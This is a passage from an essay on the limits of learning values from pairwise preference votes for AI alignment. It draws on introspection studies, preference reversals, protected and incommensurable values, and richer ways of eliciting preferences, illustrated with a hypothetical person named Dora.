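Substituting this into the model reproduces the observed log-odds exactly, so every ranking of the replies fits every possible set of votes. Without defaults, the majority shows which reply in each pair is better, but not by how much, because a multiplier of β_ij = ℓ_ij / (v_i − v_j) makes a gap of any size fit, provided the gap has the right sign.

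The check for mismatches also does not detect some defaults. If people lean towards confident-sounding replies, and the lean depends only on how much more confident one reply sounds than the other, the log-odds are still additive and confidence becomes part of the score.

### The reasons people give

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

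According to Nisbett and Wilson, people asked to explain a choice work out what would plausibly have caused it, rather than looking back at how they decided. In one of their studies, students read an extract from a novel, some of them without its description of a baby's messy crib. Leaving out the description made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, yet 86 per cent of the students who had read the description said it added to the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect, which suggests that both groups relied on a shared theory of what moves readers.

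Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. They also concede that some people in their stockings study may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) rejects the usual reading of that study. It argues that introspection is about the process of deciding, not its causes, so people who miss the effect of position have not failed at introspection.

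People report what drives their choices much more accurately when they know which attributes are involved. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) gave people 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, with a table showing nine attributes of each option. Participants then stated how much each attribute had mattered to them. These statements correlated with the weights fitted to their choices at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists had expected only 0.44 for homes.

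Other people, paid for accuracy, tried to guess the weights from the participants' choices. Their correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so participants seem to have known something that could not be inferred from their choices. Only about 40 per cent of participants appeared to combine graded weights on several attributes. The rest took shortcuts, such as deciding on one attribute alone or giving equal weight to everything they cared about. The correlations stayed high, at 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52, even without the participants who relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report.

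The two sets of results are compatible. A table lists what to consider, and people can apparently remember how much each item mattered, whereas nobody looking at the stockings was considering position. An annotator judging chatbot replies has no such table, but her explanation is probably still good evidence about qualities she deliberately weighed, such as accuracy. It is probably poor evidence about influences such as layout.

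### Preferences formed by the question

*The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes evidence that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it. Much of this evidence consists of preference reversals, in which people rank the same options differently when asked in two ways that should give the same ranking.

In *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, Mellers, Weber and colleagues examined reversals in which people chose one apartment but rated another as more attractive. The attribute that people judged more important affected their choices more than their ratings. For example, a renter might give cheapness a weight of 3 when choosing but only 1.5 when rating, and give closeness to work a weight of 1 in both. If one apartment scores 1 on cheapness and 0 on closeness, and another scores 0 on cheapness and 2 on closeness, she chooses the cheap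 one, by 3 to 2, but rates the close one higher, by 2 to 1.5.

Mellers and colleagues argue that something stable lies beneath such reversals. How good a low rent or a short journey is for someone can stay the same across tasks, while the weights or the strategy for combining them change. This responds to Slovic's doubt about the sense in which preferences exist, but it does little to help estimate a person vector if the weights are what changes, because the vector consists of weights. The same person could get a different vector from ratings, which PRISM contains, than from choices, which Community Alignment contains, however much data there was. To expose the problem, researchers would have to ask the same question in two different ways, because people may construct the same answer each time a question is simply repeated.

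Using an AI system can also change what people prefer. Kanwal and Tran propose treating preferences as developing through interaction with the system, whereas most alignment methods treat them as a fixed target. If a chatbot always gave Dora practical advice about dams, she might gradually come to want practical advice, and her later choices would then seem to confirm the chatbot's initial estimate of her preferences.

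### Refusing to trade

Psychologists call a value protected, or sacred, if a person refuses to give up any of it for any amount of something else. Dora's refusal to lose the river is an example, and a weighted sum cannot represent it. If the river has weight w₁ and savings on electricity have weight w₂, any saving larger than w₁/w₂ makes up for losing one unit of river, and raising w₁ only increases the saving required. Setting w₂ to zero rules out the trade, but it also implies that Dora does not care about her electricity bill even when no river is at stake.

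More complicated formulas also fail if they give each option a single number and both values vary continuously. Dora prefers cheap electricity to expensive at every level of river health, so there must be a gap between the two scores at each level. These gaps cannot overlap, because any improvement in the river outweighs any saving. Each gap therefore contains a different fraction, but a continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions, so no such scores exist.

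When the range of options is limited, a large weight can produce the same choices as a refusal to trade. If river health comes in whole units and savings never exceed 10, a weight of 11 on river health and 1 on savings puts every pair in the right order. These weights give the wrong order only when someone offers a saving of 12. Even with a saving of 10, the Bradley–Terry model would predict that Dora turns it down for one unit of river health only 73 per cent of the time. Larger weights would raise that figure, but the usual penalty on large weights shrinks them. Refusing to trade also doesn't help Dora choose when every plan harms some river, and she may then have to compare the damage.

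Values are incommensurable when a person has no common scale on which to compare them. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, an emigrant compares a poor democracy with a secure country that lacks political freedom and finds neither better. If the secure country offers her slightly higher pay, she still finds neither better, although she prefers the secure country with the raise to the same country without it. No set of scores for the three options can fit these preferences. The two countries would need equal scores because she finds neither better, and the raise would then put the secure country ahead of the democracy.

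Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people had gaps of this kind in their preferences. They suggest, among other options, keeping a separate score for each value. If the freedom score is listed first and the security score second, the democracy might score (3, 1), the secure country (1, 3) and the same country with the raise (1, 3.2). The raise then improves the secure country, but neither version of that country beats the democracy on both values.

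In their account of human decisions, people first evaluate options by each value, then combine the values where they are willing to, and then decide. The middle step can leave some options unranked. It can also give one value strict priority or set a minimum for it, and either of these would represent Dora's refusal. Forced choices hide these differences because they always produce a vote, so to detect them researchers would have to let people abstain or ask them for their reasons.

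### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Smart and colleagues object to any use of preferences as a substitute for values. They regard values as part of how societies organize themselves, and think that reducing them to choices between two replies removes the cultural context that gives them meaning. Of the 94 alignment papers they reviewed, 90 per cent treated values as measurable, 91 per cent did not say which group's values AI should follow, and only 3 per cent described values "thickly", as part of people's social lives. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes a similar case for "thick models of value" that can distinguish lasting values from passing preferences.

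The percentages describe only one part of the field. Smart and colleagues drew their sample from work that cited four influential papers, mostly about training AI on human feedback, so a high proportion of preference-based methods was likely from the start. The readers who classified the papers also found some questions hard to answer consistently. They agreed only 53 per cent of the time on whether a paper's description of values was thick or thin. Smart and colleagues report an average agreement of around 85 per cent, but their figures for the 15 individual questions average 70 per cent.

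People usually defend the use of preferences on practical grounds. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) note in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* that comparisons are a relatively easy way for people to supply training data, and nobody has thick descriptions of people's values on the scale of Community Alignment. These reasons justify using choices as evidence about values, but not making the satisfaction of predicted preferences the goal. Smart and colleagues' criticism applies most strongly to that further step.

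### Asking better questions

Peng and colleagues ask people which option they prefer and which features mattered to them. A program uses the answers to add comparisons that nobody made. If someone prefers a small red mushroom to a large green one because of its colour, the program assumes that size was irrelevant and adds a comparison in which a large red mushroom beats a small green one. For the woman who always chose family doctors who explained things, one such answer would let the program add the missing comparison between a specialist who explains and a family doctor who does not.

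In a study with 36 people, 12 for each type of question, the richer answers produced more accurate reward models from fewer comparisons, especially when few features mattered. Describing the important features did not significantly increase time or frustration, though a moderate difference could easily go undetected with only 12 people per group. Peng and colleagues gave participants a scoring rule and trained them to apply it, so the study shows that people can pass on reasons they have been given but doesn't show that they know their own.

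Treating every unmentioned feature as irrelevant can help or harm. With the stockings, it would remove the influence of position, which is good because nobody values stockings for being on the right. But it would also remove the influence of a value that someone acts on but cannot put into words, and the invented comparisons would then count as evidence against that value.

In a conversation, Dora could say that she refuses to trade, however large the saving. Her choices show only that the savings offered so far were not enough. She could also explain what she counts as harm to a river. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that decisions alone may contain too little information about such concepts, and that language models may have learned much of the concepts' meaning from text.

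Conversation is less likely to reveal influences that people do not notice, since Nisbett and Wilson's participants denied the effect of position even when asked about it directly. If Dora's preference is still forming, the questions may also shape it, so her approval of the resulting summary would be weak evidence that the summary was accurate.

With more time or help, judges could notice differences that they would otherwise overlook. In Xing's model, the number of comparisons needed to tell which of two replies is better grows roughly in proportion to 1/β², so a tenth of the attention requires about 100 times as many comparisons. Choosing questions cleverly cannot make up for a lack of attention. An assistant that pointed out the buried figure about the river would raise β. One that only recommended a reply might raise η instead, and the votes would look just as decisive. Xing leaves experiments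 on extra time and AI assistance to future work.

Response times might help identify difficult comparisons. Xing analysed 31,854 judgements by 25 people about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Judgements took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The times carried information about the size of the difference that the choices almost entirely lacked. But someone who misses an error in a fluent reply may also answer quickly, and the speed would then make an overlooked difference look like an obvious one.
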